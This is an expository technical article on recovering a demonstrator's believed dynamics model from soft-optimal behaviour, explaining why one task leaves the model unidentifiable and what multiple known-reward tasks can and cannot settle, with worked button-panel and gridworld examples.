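# Learning a demonstrator's dynamics model from behaviour: why it is unidentifiable, and what tasks with known rewards resolve

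## What is a demonstrator's dynamics model, and how does it shape behaviour?

A demonstrator is a person, animal or machine whose behaviour an observer watches and hopes to learn from. Its dynamics model is the set of beliefs about cause and effect on which it acts. Most methods for inferring what a demonstrator wants assume that it knows what its actions do. People are often wrong about that, and an observer who overlooks the mistake will attribute the resulting behaviour to clumsiness or a strange goal. Researchers in machine learning and econometrics have therefore asked when an observer can recover these beliefs from behaviour. The answer depends heavily on what the observer already knows about the demonstrator's goals.

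In a simple example, a person at a panel with two buttons, 0 and 1, is always in one of two states, 1 or 2. The person wants to be in state 2 and believes that, from either state, button 1 leads to state 2 and button 0 leads to state 1. But the wires are crossed, so button 1 leads to state 1 and button 0 leads to state 2.

The standard formal description of choice over time is the Markov decision process, and the panel has an example of each of its parts. The *states*, s, are the situations the person can be in. The *actions*, a, are the two buttons. The *dynamics*, T(s′|s,a), give the probability of next state s′ after action a in state s. The *reward*, R(s,a,s′), scores each step. Here it is 1 when a press takes the person to state 2 or keeps them there, and 0 otherwise. The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so with γ = 0.9 a reward one step away counts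 for nine tenths of an immediate one. A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer who watches for long enough can estimate the policy by counting presses.

With the wires crossed, there are two sets of dynamics to consider. The *real dynamics* govern what happens, so button 1 leads to state 1. The *internal dynamics* are the ones the demonstrator acts as if it believed, in which button 1 leads to state 2. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) drew the distinction in these terms in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* and proposed that behaviour which looks poor in the real world may be close to optimal under the person's internal dynamics.

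### The soft-optimal model

An ideal planner with the person's beliefs would press button 1 every time. Hardly anybody is that consistent, and a model that rules out button 0 altogether has no way to account for the first time the person presses it. Reddy and colleagues use a gentler model, in which actions that look better to the demonstrator are more likely and no action has probability zero. A demonstrator who fits it is *soft-optimal*. The model has three equations:

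Q(s,a) = sum over s′ of T(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log( sum over a of exp Q(s,a) )

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

Q(s,a) is the soft Q-value of an action: the reward the person expects from the next step, plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V(s) is the soft value of a state, a smoothed version of the largest Q-value available there. Q and V are defined in terms of each other, and their two equations together form the soft Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution for any given dynamics, reward and discount below 1. The last line, the softmax rule, turns Q-values into choice probabilities.

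The T in these equations is the internal dynamics. The real dynamics do not appear in them. They determine which state the person faces next, but do not affect what the person does there.

For the panel the solution takes a few lines. Each button has the same believed effect from both states, so both states have the same value V. Button 1 then has Q = 1 + γV and button 0 has Q = γV. Substituting these into the equation for V gives V = γV + log(1 + e), hence V = log(1 + e)/(1 − γ), which is about 13.1 when γ = 0.9. The two Q-values are about 12.8 and 11.8. The probability of pressing button 1 comes out as e/(1 + e), or about 73%, and the discount has dropped out of it. It drops out because the person expects equally good prospects after either press, and choice depends only on differences between Q-values. For any two actions a and b,

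log[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

An observer learns from a soft-optimal demonstrator almost entirely through this last equation. The observer can infer differences between Q-values from the demonstrator's behaviour, and must then work out what produced those differences.

A soft-optimal demonstrator leans a little towards states that leave good options open, because having more good actions raises a state's soft value. A state with two equally good actions, each worth q, has soft value q + log 2, about 0.69 more than either action is worth. Boltzmann rationality, a closely related model, uses the same exponential choice rule but applies it to ordinary optimal Q-values, which don't include this bonus. The bonus has no effect on the choice between the two buttons on the panel, so both models give the same 73% there. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse the two as separate models in *Quantifying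 the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, though looser usage often conflates them.

### Where the randomness comes from

Researchers in machine learning and econometrics derived these equations independently, and they disagree about what happens when the person presses button 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and compares the two accounts.

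In the machine-learning account, the person values variety as well as reward, and maximises the discounted sum of reward plus the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how spread out the choices are. Entropy is zero for somebody who always presses the same button and log 2, about 0.69, for somebody who chooses between two buttons by tossing a fair coin. By the person's own estimate, always pressing button 1 at the panel scores 1 per step. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 in reward plus 0.69 in entropy, or 1.19. Pressing button 1 73% of the time scores 0.73 plus 0.58, or 1.31, and no other mixture scores higher.

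In the econometric account, every action carries a small extra payoff at each step, a *preference shock*, which the person sees and the observer does not. The person picks the action with the largest sum of Q-value and shock, so the account assumes no taste for variety and, strictly, no randomness in how the person chooses. If the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the choices the observer sees follow exactly the softmax probabilities. The person presses button 0 whenever its shock exceeds button 1's by more than 1, which happens on 27% of presses.

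The two accounts also give the same total, because the average shock attached to the chosen action equals the entropy of the policy, so no amount of choice data could distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find a taste for entropy odd as an economic assumption, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. They mention that work by Matějka and McKay motivates the softmax without this taste, using entropy to represent the cost of acquiring information, but that result covers a single choice and does not carry over directly to a sequence of choices.

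Recovering beliefs depends little on which account is right, but it does require the unexplained part of behaviour to be noise of this kind. The econometric version explicitly requires the shocks to be independent from one step to the next, which Rawat and Rust describe as a restrictive assumption that economists make largely for ease of computation. Suppose the person has a lasting preference for button 0 because it is nearer. That preference narrows the gap between the Q-values, and an observer who does not know about it will mistake the narrower gap for a weaker belief about the wiring.

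Both accounts also include a scale σ, set to 1 so far, which divides the Q-values inside the softmax. The person presses button 1 88% of the time at σ = 0.5 and 62% of the time at σ = 2. This percentage approaches 100% as σ shrinks towards zero and 50% as σ grows.

### Acting well on false beliefs

With σ = 1, the person at the panel enters state 2 on 27% of presses, compared with 50% for someone pressing at random. At σ = 0.5, the person chooses more carefully but does even worse, entering state 2 on only 12% of presses. With a false belief, unlike ordinary error, better planning leads to worse results. Reddy and colleagues call such demonstrators *misguided*, meaning that their behaviour is near-optimal under their internal dynamics but poor under the real ones.

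Their simulated users have the same problem as the person at the panel, on a larger scale. One moves around a grid of 49 squares with four direction buttons whose effects it has mixed up, so that a press meant to take it left may take it down. A variant of this user mixes up the buttons differently in different parts of the grid. Another user steers a point towards a target with arrow keys. The keys control acceleration, but the user acts as if they set velocity and there were no inertia. It overshoots, turns back, overshoots again, and sometimes leaves the arena. An onlooker who assumed that this user understood the controls would think it was dithering or oddly preferred to circle the target.

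Human errors of this sort are well documented, at least in outline. Reddy and colleagues took the steering example from a classic 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green, which found that people ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects will move. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) models another error, the illusion of control, which is people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events. In this model, the probability a person assigns to each outcome is proportional to the real probability raised to a power n. If an action really succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails, a person with n = 2 acts as if it succeeded about 84% of the time, and a person with n = 5 acts as if it almost never failed.

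Research on movement supports the idea that people use internal models. *Simplified internal models in human control of complex objects* reviews experiments in which people reached for a target while a device pushed their arm off course. Within the session they learned to cancel the push, which suggests that they had come to predict it.

The definition of internal dynamics includes the words "as if" because a person might understand the real dynamics perfectly and still plan with a cruder model, since planning with the full one takes too much effort. Reddy and colleagues raise this possibility. The person would behave the same way if they actually believed the cruder model, so an observer recovers the model behind the choices, which may not match how the person would describe the dynamics if asked.

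An obvious objection to the panel example is that anybody would notice the crossed wires after a few presses. The model can't represent this learning because it holds the internal dynamics fixed. Reddy and colleagues defend the assumption for cases such as operating a robot arm remotely, where a user has had some practice and still finds the machine unintuitive. The assumption is weaker for beginners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that work on flawed demonstrators commonly assumes a policy that stays fixed over time, but the force experiments show that people can revise their internal models within an hour or so of practice.

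### Why a record of what happened is not enough

The usual way to learn dynamics is to collect triples (s,a,s′), each recording a state, an action and the state that followed, and to fit a model that predicts s′ from s and a. At the panel, 100 presses yield about 73 triples in which button 1 led to state 1 and about 27 in which button 0 led to state 2. The fitted model accurately describes the panel's crossed wiring but contains no information about the person.

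More data would only improve the estimate of how the buttons are actually wired. The data don't include the next state the person expected, because it never happened. The evidence about the person's belief is in which actions they take in which states, as when somebody who wants state 2 keeps pressing button 1. Reddy and colleagues say that the pairs (s,a) encode the expected transitions indirectly, and that decoding them requires an assumption about how people choose and some knowledge of their goals. The soft-optimal model supplies the assumption, and in their method the knowledge comes from tasks whose rewards the observer knows.

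### Planning, inverse reinforcement learning and the recovery of beliefs

The soft Bellman equation and the softmax rule relate dynamics, reward and policy, and one can try to solve for any of the three from the other two. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show the resulting problems side by side in *General agents contain world models*.

Planning takes dynamics and a reward and produces a policy. It gave the 73% above.

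Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from a policy and dynamics. It normally uses the real dynamics, on the assumption that the demonstrator knows them. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust describe it as strong, and some econometric work relaxes it to estimate subjective beliefs. At the panel, an observer using IRL with this assumption would conclude that the person wants to be in state 1. The observer couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because a person who knew the wiring and wanted state 1 would press the buttons in the same proportions.

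A false assumption about the demonstrator sometimes shows up as a poor fit to the behaviour, but an observer cannot count on this. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. A reward-only account could not adequately capture the driver's behaviour, even after the researchers also tuned the discount and the amount of randomness.

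To recover a person's beliefs, an observer infers the dynamics the person believes in from their policy and reward. Suppose the observer knows that the person wants state 2. The person presses button 1 rather than button 0 at odds of e to 1, so button 1 must have a Q-value 1 higher for them. If they knew the wiring was crossed, its Q-value would be 1 lower, so the observer can conclude that they don't know the wiring. The belief that button 1 leads to state 2 fits the presses exactly, but other beliefs might too.

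Richens and colleagues describe their result as filling in this missing direction, but their main theorem recovers the real dynamics from agents that are competent in the real environment. It recovers the agent's own model, which may be false, only if one assumes instead that the agent would be competent in an environment that matched that model.

### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and Hong and colleagues place the inference of rewards from human behaviour "at the center of value alignment". A system that mistakes a false belief for a preference learns the wrong goal, and the more competent it is, the worse the result. For example, an assistant trained on the panel data would hold the person firmly in state 1. Less obvious cases are more worrying. In the gridworlds that Hong and colleagues simulate, moves go astray 30%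 of the time, and a demonstrator who underrates this risk heads past a nearby, safe reward towards a distant one. An observer who assumes that the demonstrator knows the odds can explain the route only by overestimating how much the demonstrator values the distant reward.

Researchers disagree about how much damage a small error in the assumed dynamics can do. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1. They proved that, for almost any sensible model of behaviour, if the assumed dynamics differ at all from those the demonstrator uses, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. The panel illustrates why. The person is certain that button 1 never leads to state 1, so a reward of 100 for that transition would not change which buttons they press, even though the real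 wiring makes button 1 lead to state 1 every time.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by assuming that the data determine a unique reward and that the choice probabilities respond smoothly to it, in a sense called strong log-concavity. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most proportional to the error in the dynamics. The constant can be large. With two actions, rewards no bigger than 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the mismatch between the assumed and true policies is already 400 times the error in the dynamics. In their gridworlds, the reward error grew much more slowly than that. Skalse and Abate object that the uniqueness assumption fails in most real cases and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds.

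The two results differ in large part because they allow different rewards. In its general form, Skalse and Abate's theorem lets a reward depend on the whole transition, including transitions the demonstrator thinks are impossible. They acknowledge that the theorem might not hold for a narrower class of rewards. In the panel example, a reward that depends only on the state entered cannot include the hidden 100. That restriction does not solve the problem of the crossed wires, which requires a better account of what the person believes.

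## Why do many dynamics models fit the same behaviour on one task?

A dynamics model is *identifiable* if unlimited data on behaviour would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. An observer who has seen someone press a button ten times may be unsure what the person believes because the sample is small, and more observations would resolve this doubt. If the model is unidentifiable, doubt would remain even if the observer knew the exact probability of every action in every state, because many sets of beliefs produce exactly those probabilities.

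Even if the observer knows the exact policy, the reward, the discount and the noise scale (σ = 1), one task gives far too little information to identify the dynamics model, except in special cases.

### What choices reveal about value

Choice depends only on differences between Q-values, so the policy determines the Q-values in each state only up to an additive constant. The policy does determine log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which Rawat and Rust note is called the *advantage* of the action in reinforcement learning.

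So the observer can compare two actions in one state but cannot directly compare two states. This is a problem because a belief about an action is a belief about which states it leads to. To conclude from a press that the demonstrator expects to reach state 2, the observer has to know how much better state 2 is than state 1 for the demonstrator. Part of that difference is the immediate reward, which is known. The rest is expected future reward, which depends on the beliefs the observer is trying to infer.

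### An equation for the beliefs

The observer can avoid this problem by choosing any action as a *baseline*, a0, and comparing the others with it. The derivation below assumes that the reward depends only on the state entered, R(s′), and that no state ends the task.

Let U(s′) = R(s′) + γV(s′), which is everything the demonstrator gains by entering s′. Let T_a be the table of believed probabilities for action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let T_0 be the same table for the baseline action. The soft Q-value of an action is then the average of U over the next states the demonstrator expects, or T_a U for all states at once. Subtracting the baseline's Q-values gives

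log[ π(a|s) / π(a0|s) ] = entry s of (T_a − T_0)U.

The observer knows the left side. U is still unknown because it contains V, but the softmax rule for the baseline action gives V = T_0 U − log π_0, where log π_0 lists log π(a0|s) for every state. Substituting this into U = R + γV and collecting the terms in U gives

(I − γT_0)U = W, where W(s′) = R(s′) − γ log π(a0|s′).

I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Everything in W is known from the reward and the policy. Solving for U and substituting it into the log-ratio gives

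log[ π(a|s) / π(a0|s) ] = sum over s′ of M_a(s,s′) W(s′), with M_a = (T_a − T_0)(I − γT_0)⁻¹.

M_a is the *contrast matrix* of action a. The inverse in M_a equals I + γT_0 + γ²T_0² + …, which counts the discounted visits to each state by someone who always takes the baseline action. M_a(s,s′) is therefore the number of extra discounted visits to s′ that the demonstrator expects from taking a once in state s and the baseline action from then on, compared with taking the baseline action from the start. Nobody has to behave this way, since the baseline is only a common reference for comparing actions. Each row of M_a sums to zero because extra visits to one state mean fewer visits to others.

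There is one such equation for each state and each action other than the baseline. Any dynamics that satisfy all of them reproduce the policy exactly, so we can learn nothing more about the demonstrator's beliefs from one task.

### Three beliefs behind the same presses

At the panel, with button 0 as the baseline, W is about 1.18 for state 1 and 2.18 for state 2. The person's belief gives a contrast matrix with −1 and 1 in each row, so the equation yields 2.18 − 1.18 = 1, which is the log of the observed odds of e to 1.

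No other belief fits this person's behaviour. Let q₁ and q₂ be the believed chances that button 0 leads to state 2 from states 1 and 2, respectively. The equations require the believed chance that button 1 keeps the person in state 2 to be 1 + 0.9q₁ + 0.1q₂. A probability cannot exceed 1, so q₁ and q₂ must both be zero, and the person must believe that button 1 always leads to state 2. The observer can identify this belief because it is as extreme as possible and the panel has only two states, one good and one bad.

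The beliefs of less certain people are harder to infer from their behaviour. Suppose somebody with the same goal presses button 1 in both states 62% of the time, which makes the log-ratio 0.5. Each row of this table gives a belief that exactly fits those presses at γ = 0.9.

| Belief | Chance that button 0 leads to state 2 (from state 1, from state 2) | Chance that button 1 leads to state 2 (from state 1, from state 2) |
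|---|---|---|
| Button 1 works half the time | 0%, 0% | 50%, 50% |
| Button 1 always works, and button 0 half the time | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| State 2 tends to last | 0%, 50% | 27.5%, 77.5% |

Under the last belief, button 1 has a much smaller immediate effect than under the other two, but a person who reaches state 2 expects to stay there for a while, which makes up the difference. Under all three beliefs, pressing button 1 once instead of button 0 adds half a discounted visit to state 2, and that is all we can infer from the presses.

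Many other beliefs also fit, because the panel's dynamics have four free numbers and the policy gives only two equations, which leaves a two-dimensional family of beliefs. If the observer did not know σ, the same behaviour could also come from someone who is certain about the buttons, since that person presses button 1 in 62% of cases when σ = 2.

### Counting on a larger grid

The shortage of equations gets much worse as the number of states grows. Take the grid world that Reddy and colleagues used, with 49 squares and four direction buttons. For each square and button, a dynamics model lists 49 probabilities that sum to 1, so 48 of them are free. That makes 49 × 4 × 48 = 9,408 free numbers. One task supplies 49 × 3 = 147 equations, one for each square and each button other than the baseline. (The reward in their grid also depends on whether a move brings the person closer to the target.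 That changes the form of the equations but not their number.)

Some of the other models that fit are easy to construct. If the demonstrator believes that pressing "right" always leads to a square where U is 6, we can replace that belief with one in which the press leads with equal probability to a square where U is 10 or one where U is 2. The average is still 6, so the Q-value is the same. The old values still solve the soft Bellman equation, and no choice anywhere on the grid changes. The same swap works for any square and button, as long as the average U stays the same. This ambiguity did not arise for the person at the panel because no gamble has the same average U as reaching the best state for certain, or the worst.

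Even direct access to the Q-values would help very little. The observer would have 196 equations instead of 147, which would leave 9,212 free numbers instead of 9,261 around a model with no zero probabilities. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) study this easier problem for machines that store Q-values. They call the obstacle *value equivalence*, meaning that different dynamics can share the same value functions and optimal policies. In their example, a maze with a single rewarded goal, the optimal value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. The Q-values therefore show whether a move brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to.

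The count assumes that the demonstrator may hold any probabilities. An observer who can rule most of them out has far fewer models to consider. If the demonstrator believes that every action has one certain outcome, for instance, only a finite number of models remain. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) gives a method for this deterministic case. When the reward is known, the Bellman equation gives the value of the next state as [Q(s,a) − r(s,a)]/γ, which identifies the next state if every state has a different value. The method tolerates small errors in the Q-values, up to a little under a quarter of the smallest gap between two state values at γ = 0.9. Letcher and colleagues also prove that one generic goal is enough to identify the dynamics of a finite deterministic environment.

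These results are a best case for an observer. They assume that the Q-values are known, whereas a person's choices reveal only differences between them. Symmetry can also give several states the same value, as it does for the four neighbours of a target in the middle of an open grid. Restricting the models to deterministic outcomes is also a substantive assumption about the person's beliefs, since it excludes somebody who thinks that a button works 84% of the time.

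Economists usually restrict the dynamics differently, by assuming a known form with few parameters. Rawat and Rust find that when the reward and the discount are also unknown, there are far more unknowns than the policy can determine, and they name parametric forms as a common remedy. For example, a model of the illusion of control in which a single number distorts all the real probabilities has only one unknown, and 147 equations would normally be more than enough to determine it. However, if the assumed form is wrong, the estimate will be precise but incorrect.

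### Does every action lead to the best state?

Reddy and colleagues suggest that, with only one task, the fitted dynamics may assign probability one to the next state with the highest reward, whatever the current state and whatever the person does. In a navigation task, for example, every button would lead straight to the target.

We can test this account with the log-ratio equation. If every action leads to the same next state, then T_a equals T_0, every entry of M_a is zero, and every log-ratio is zero. The demonstrator would therefore press each of the four buttons 25% of the time, but a demonstrator heading for the target doesn't press them equally often. So a model in which every action turns out well cannot explain the behaviour, as long as the soft Bellman equation holds exactly.

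A subtler version does survive. We can take any model that fits, find the squares where U is highest and lowest, and replace the believed outcome of every press with a gamble between those two squares, choosing the odds so that the average of U stays the same. By the argument above, the new model fits exactly as well as the old one. The person now seems to believe that each press will send them to either the best square on the grid or the worst. The buttons they press often have a good chance of reaching the best square, and the ones they rarely press probably lead to the worst. This is an absurd description of what anybody thinks a direction button does, but no amount of data from that one task counts against it.

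A close fit on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured the demonstrator's beliefs. The absurd model predicts the next press on the same task perfectly. Its faults appear when an observer uses it to infer the person's goal, or to predict what they will do once the goal changes. More tasks narrow the set of models that fit, because the same beliefs must then explain several policies.

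A fitting procedure can still return the cruder model if it does not strictly enforce the soft Bellman equation. Reddy and colleagues add a penalty for violating the equation, and a conference reviewer of their paper remarked that this in effect turns the constraint into a second objective, which need not reach zero. A rough calculation with their grid settings shows how weak the penalty can be. Suppose that in each square the demonstrator presses one button 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and that the fitted Q-values match these choices while the fitted dynamics send every press to the target. The squared errors in the Bellman equation then add up to about 769 over the whole grid, which the penalty multiplies by 0.001 to give about 0.77.

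A model that obeyed the equation under the same dynamics would have to predict uniform choice, which would lower the log-likelihood by about 1.22 for every press observed. Violating the equation everywhere adds less to the loss than mispredicting a single press. A model that satisfies the equation exactly still has the lowest total loss, but only by 0.77. With a thousand demonstrations of ten steps each, the total is around 1,700, so an optimiser that stops slightly early could easily miss the difference. The reviewer also asked for a clearer statement that the dynamics model needs some form of regularisation, meaning extra pressure towards plausible models.

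### Why a perfect planner reveals less than a noisy one

In the soft-optimal model, a person's errors and inconsistencies are the main source of information about their beliefs, because how often they pick the worse action shows how much worse they think it is.

A perfect planner who wants state 2 and always presses button 1 reveals less about their beliefs than the soft-optimal person at the panel. The observer learns only that the planner thinks button 1 is at least as likely as button 0 to lead to state 2, from either state. The planner may be certain what each button does, or may give button 1 a 51% chance of leading to state 2 and button 0 a 50% chance. If the four probabilities, one for each button in each state, are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a quarter of all possible beliefs fit the planner's behaviour. The beliefs that fit the soft-optimal person's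 behaviour lie on a surface with zero volume.

*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) gives the general condition for a perfect planner whose reward depends on the current state. An action is optimal if switching once to any other action, and then returning to the optimal policy, does not increase the discounted reward. This condition uses the same contrast as the log-ratio equation, but the baseline is the demonstrator's own policy and the equation becomes an inequality. On the grid, a planner with one best button in each square supplies 147 inequalities. Each equation from a noisy demonstrator would remove one free number, but a strict inequality removes none. The observer also does not learn how the planner would rank the three buttons it doesn't press in a given square.

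Changing the goal does not necessarily help. Batra constructs two models that give the same optimal actions for every reward that depends only on the current state. In terms of the panel, they describe two people with these beliefs about the chance of reaching state 2:

| Person | Button 0 (from state 1, from state 2) | Button 1 (from state 1, from state 2) | Gain from button 1 (from state 1, from state 2) |
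|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20%, 30% | 60%, 50% | 40 points, 20 points |
| Ben | 40%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 10 points, 30 points |

Ann and Ben both think that button 1 is the better way to reach state 2, wherever they start. If they were perfect planners, they would both press button 1 whenever state 2 has the higher reward and button 0 whenever state 1 does. If they were soft-optimal, we could tell them apart from their behaviour on a single task. Each person's log-ratio in a state is proportional to the gain in the last column, so Ann's would be twice as large in state 1 as in state 2, while Ben's would be a third as large in state 1 as in state 2. These ratios would be the same for any reward that does not leave them indifferent between the states.

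Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, face the same problem when they use doctors' treatment decisions from hospital records to help estimate how patients respond. They want the real dynamics, so they assume that the doctors understand them reasonably well. In their model, all the treatments that doctors use in a given state are nearly equally good, and the treatments they avoid are worse by at least a set margin. This again gives only inequalities, which infinitely many dynamics satisfy even though the reward is known. The inequalities are still informative, because the researchers found that nearly all candidate dynamics drawn at random from what the recorded outcomes allowed would violate them. One of their two methods picks out a single model, and the other estimates a probability distribution over the models that satisfy the inequalities.

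The advantage of a noisy demonstrator fades when the noise is very small. At the original panel, somebody with σ = 0.1 presses button 0 about once in 22,000 presses, and somebody with σ = 0.05 about once in 485 million. With unlimited data, the observer could still measure these odds and apply the log-ratio equation, but in any realistic record both people would look like perfect planners.

The advantage also depends on what causes the noise. Benac and colleagues argue that doctors often choose among drugs with similar effects without ranking them. If doctors give one drug to 60% of patients in a given condition and another to the remaining 40%, the first drug has a Q-value 0.41 higher under the soft-optimal model, and an observer would adjust the beliefs attributed to the doctors until they produced exactly that gap. Under the model of Benac and colleagues, the observer could conclude from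 the records only that the doctors consider both drugs acceptable, because the 60% might reflect habit or the way the hospital collected its data.

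## What do several tasks with known rewards settle, and what do they leave open?

Someone who crosses the 49-square grid towards one target and then towards another presses different buttons on the two trips, but has the same beliefs about what each button does. The observer therefore has two policies that one set of beliefs must explain. Enough tasks of this kind determine every contrast matrix M_a, which describes the differences the demonstrator expects between an action and the baseline action. They usually don't determine the dynamics, no matter how many tasks the observer adds, so the observer needs a different kind of evidence for that.

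### How many tasks, and how different

Each task i has its own reward R_i and policy π_i, and so its own W_i. The contrast matrix stays the same from task to task because it depends only on the beliefs and the discount. For every task, then,

log[ π_i(a|s) / π_i(a0|s) ] = sum over s′ of M_a(s,s′) W_i(s′).

The observer knows the left side and W_i, so this is a linear equation in one row of M_a. The row has |S| entries, one for each state, and they sum to zero. That leaves |S| − 1 unknowns, and each task gives one equation.

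The observer can solve for the row once the vectors W_1, …, W_n and the constant vector (1, 1, …, 1) together span all |S| dimensions, meaning that every list of |S| numbers is a weighted sum of them. The constant vector requires no task, because the row's entries sum to zero whatever the demonstrator believes. So the observer needs at least |S| − 1 tasks, which is 48 on the grid. The same 48 tasks work for every row, because W_i does not depend on the square or the button. If the vectors don't span, there is a nonzero list of numbers z that sums to zero and has a zero dot product with every W_i, so adding any multiple of z to a row of M_a leaves every equation satisfied.

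Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an unknown reward from behaviour under known dynamics, needs far less variety. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that two environments can be enough to determine a reward up to an added constant. They are enough exactly when a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics has rank 2|S| − 1 (the rank counts the independent rows). On the grid, a single policy fixes 147 numbers in either problem, out of 196 for a reward on each square and button and 9,408 free numbers for a dynamics model.

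A new task helps only to the extent that its W differs from a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) prove the corresponding result for models that machines use for planning in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If two models agree on the expected value of several functions of the next state, they also agree on every weighted sum of them, so checking such a sum rules out no further models.

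Near-duplicates are almost as bad. Take a world with three states and two actions, and suppose that the first task gives W_1 = (0, 1, 0). If the second gives (0, 0, 1), its log-ratio is simply the third entry of the row. If it gives (0, 1, 0.1), the observer must subtract one log-ratio from the other and multiply the result by 10, which multiplies the errors too. With 1,600 choices per task in the relevant state, split about evenly between the actions, each log-ratio has a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of the third entry is then 0.05 with the distinct task and 0.71 with the near-duplicate. The near-duplicate would need 200 times as many choices, or 320,000 per task, to do as well. (This treats W as exact. In practice it contains an estimated log-probability and adds some error of its own.)

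Several changes that look like new tasks are duplicates or close to it:

- Adding the same amount to the reward for every state changes no choices, and it shifts W only by a constant.
- Doubling all the rewards roughly doubles W, apart from a constant, when the rewards are very small or very large. The doubled task carries new information only in between.
- Moving the target to a neighbouring square barely changes the button presses of somebody on the far side of the grid.

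Tasks with known rewards can't reveal how a person expects a feature of the world to change if the person thinks that feature doesn't affect reward in any of them. Suppose the panel has a lamp that glows red or green, no task's reward depends on its colour, and the person thinks the colour affects nothing else. The red and green versions of a state then have the same value to the person in every task. The observer can't tell which colour the person expects after a press, and adding more tasks whose rewards don't depend on the lamp won't help.

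Sampling error can also hide dependence between tasks. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small perturbations, so a rank test on estimated dynamics may mislead. The same is true of estimated W vectors, because noise will make even exact duplicates look independent. It is safer to calculate how large an error in M_a the least distinctive combination of tasks would allow.

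The grid used by Reddy and colleagues has 49 tasks, one for each possible target, and the minimum is 48. In their simulations, the learned dynamics were more accurate when there were more training tasks. They were also more accurate for the user who mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere than for the one whose confusion varied by location.

### What no state reward can reveal

Suppose now that the observer has all the tasks they could want and knows every M_a exactly. The definition M_a = (T_a − T_0)(I − γT_0)⁻¹ still has the baseline table T_0 on both sides of the comparison, and nothing so far says what T_0 is. Choose any valid table of probabilities P′ and define

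T′_0 = P′ and T′_a = P′ + M_a(I − γP′).

These dynamics fit every task exactly as well as the original ones. The rows of T′_a sum to 1, because the rows of P′ do and the rows of M_a(I − γP′) sum to zero. The new contrast matrix, (T′_a − T′_0)(I − γP′)⁻¹, is still M_a. The log-ratio equations depend on the dynamics only through M_a, so the demonstrator's policy also satisfies them under the new dynamics, and both sets of dynamics predict the same behaviour. This holds for every reward that depends only on the state entered, including untested ones.

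The only condition is that no entry of T′_a is negative. If the original model has no zero probabilities, a small enough change to T_0 in any direction meets it.

On the grid, 48 independent tasks determine 3 × 49 × 48 = 7,056 numbers, one contrast matrix for each button other than the baseline. That leaves 9,408 − 7,056 = 2,352 free numbers, as many as in one button's table, and further tasks remove none of them. Grimm and colleagues start from the same total of 9,408 and can reduce it to zero, because in their setting the modeller checks the expected value after each action separately. From a person's choices, we can infer only how that expected value differs between actions.

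Somewhat richer rewards don't help either. Suppose the reward is f(s,a) + g(s′), where s and a are the current state and action and s′ is the state entered. The log-ratio equation then gains the known term f(s,a) − f(s,a0), W becomes g(s′) + γf(s′,a0) − γ log π(a0|s′), and the dynamics still enter only through M_a. So penalizing certain presses would not resolve the ambiguity. Rewarding the reduction in distance to the target would not resolve it either, because that reduction is the old distance minus the new one, which has the same form. A flat bonus for any move that brings the person closer cannot be written as such a sum, and it can help.

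IRL has a similar limit. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather or a market price, evolves independently of everything else in the model, including the demonstrator's actions.

### Two models that agree on every goal

A small example with two states, two actions and γ = 0.5 shows how different the remaining models can be. The table gives the believed chance of reaching state 2.

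| Model | Action 0 (from state 1, from state 2) | Action 1 (from state 1, from state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 60% | 60%, 80% |
| B | 30%, 30% | 80%, 55% |

With two states, each row of M_1 depends on a single number, the extra discounted visits to state 2. This number is the immediate gain from action 1 divided by 1 − γ(q₂ − q₁), where q₁ and q₂ are the chances that action 0 leads to state 2 from states 1 and 2. Under model A, the gains are 0.4 and 0.2 and the divisor is 0.8, which gives 0.5 and 0.25. Under model B, the gains are 0.5 and 0.25 and the divisor is 1, which gives the same values.

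If entering state 2 earns a reward of 1, both models predict action 1 with probability 61.4% in state 1 and 55.8% in state 2. If it earns 10, both predict 98.9% and 90.3%. The models also agree for any other reward on the two states. With |S| = 2, one task was enough to determine M_1, so the observer would learn nothing more from further tasks with such rewards.

The two models still describe people with different beliefs. A person who believes model A thinks that state 2 tends to last and that action 1 makes a moderate difference. A person who believes model B thinks that after action 0 the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and that action 1 makes a bigger difference. The first would put the chance of staying in state 2 after taking action 0 at 60%, and the second would put it at 30%.

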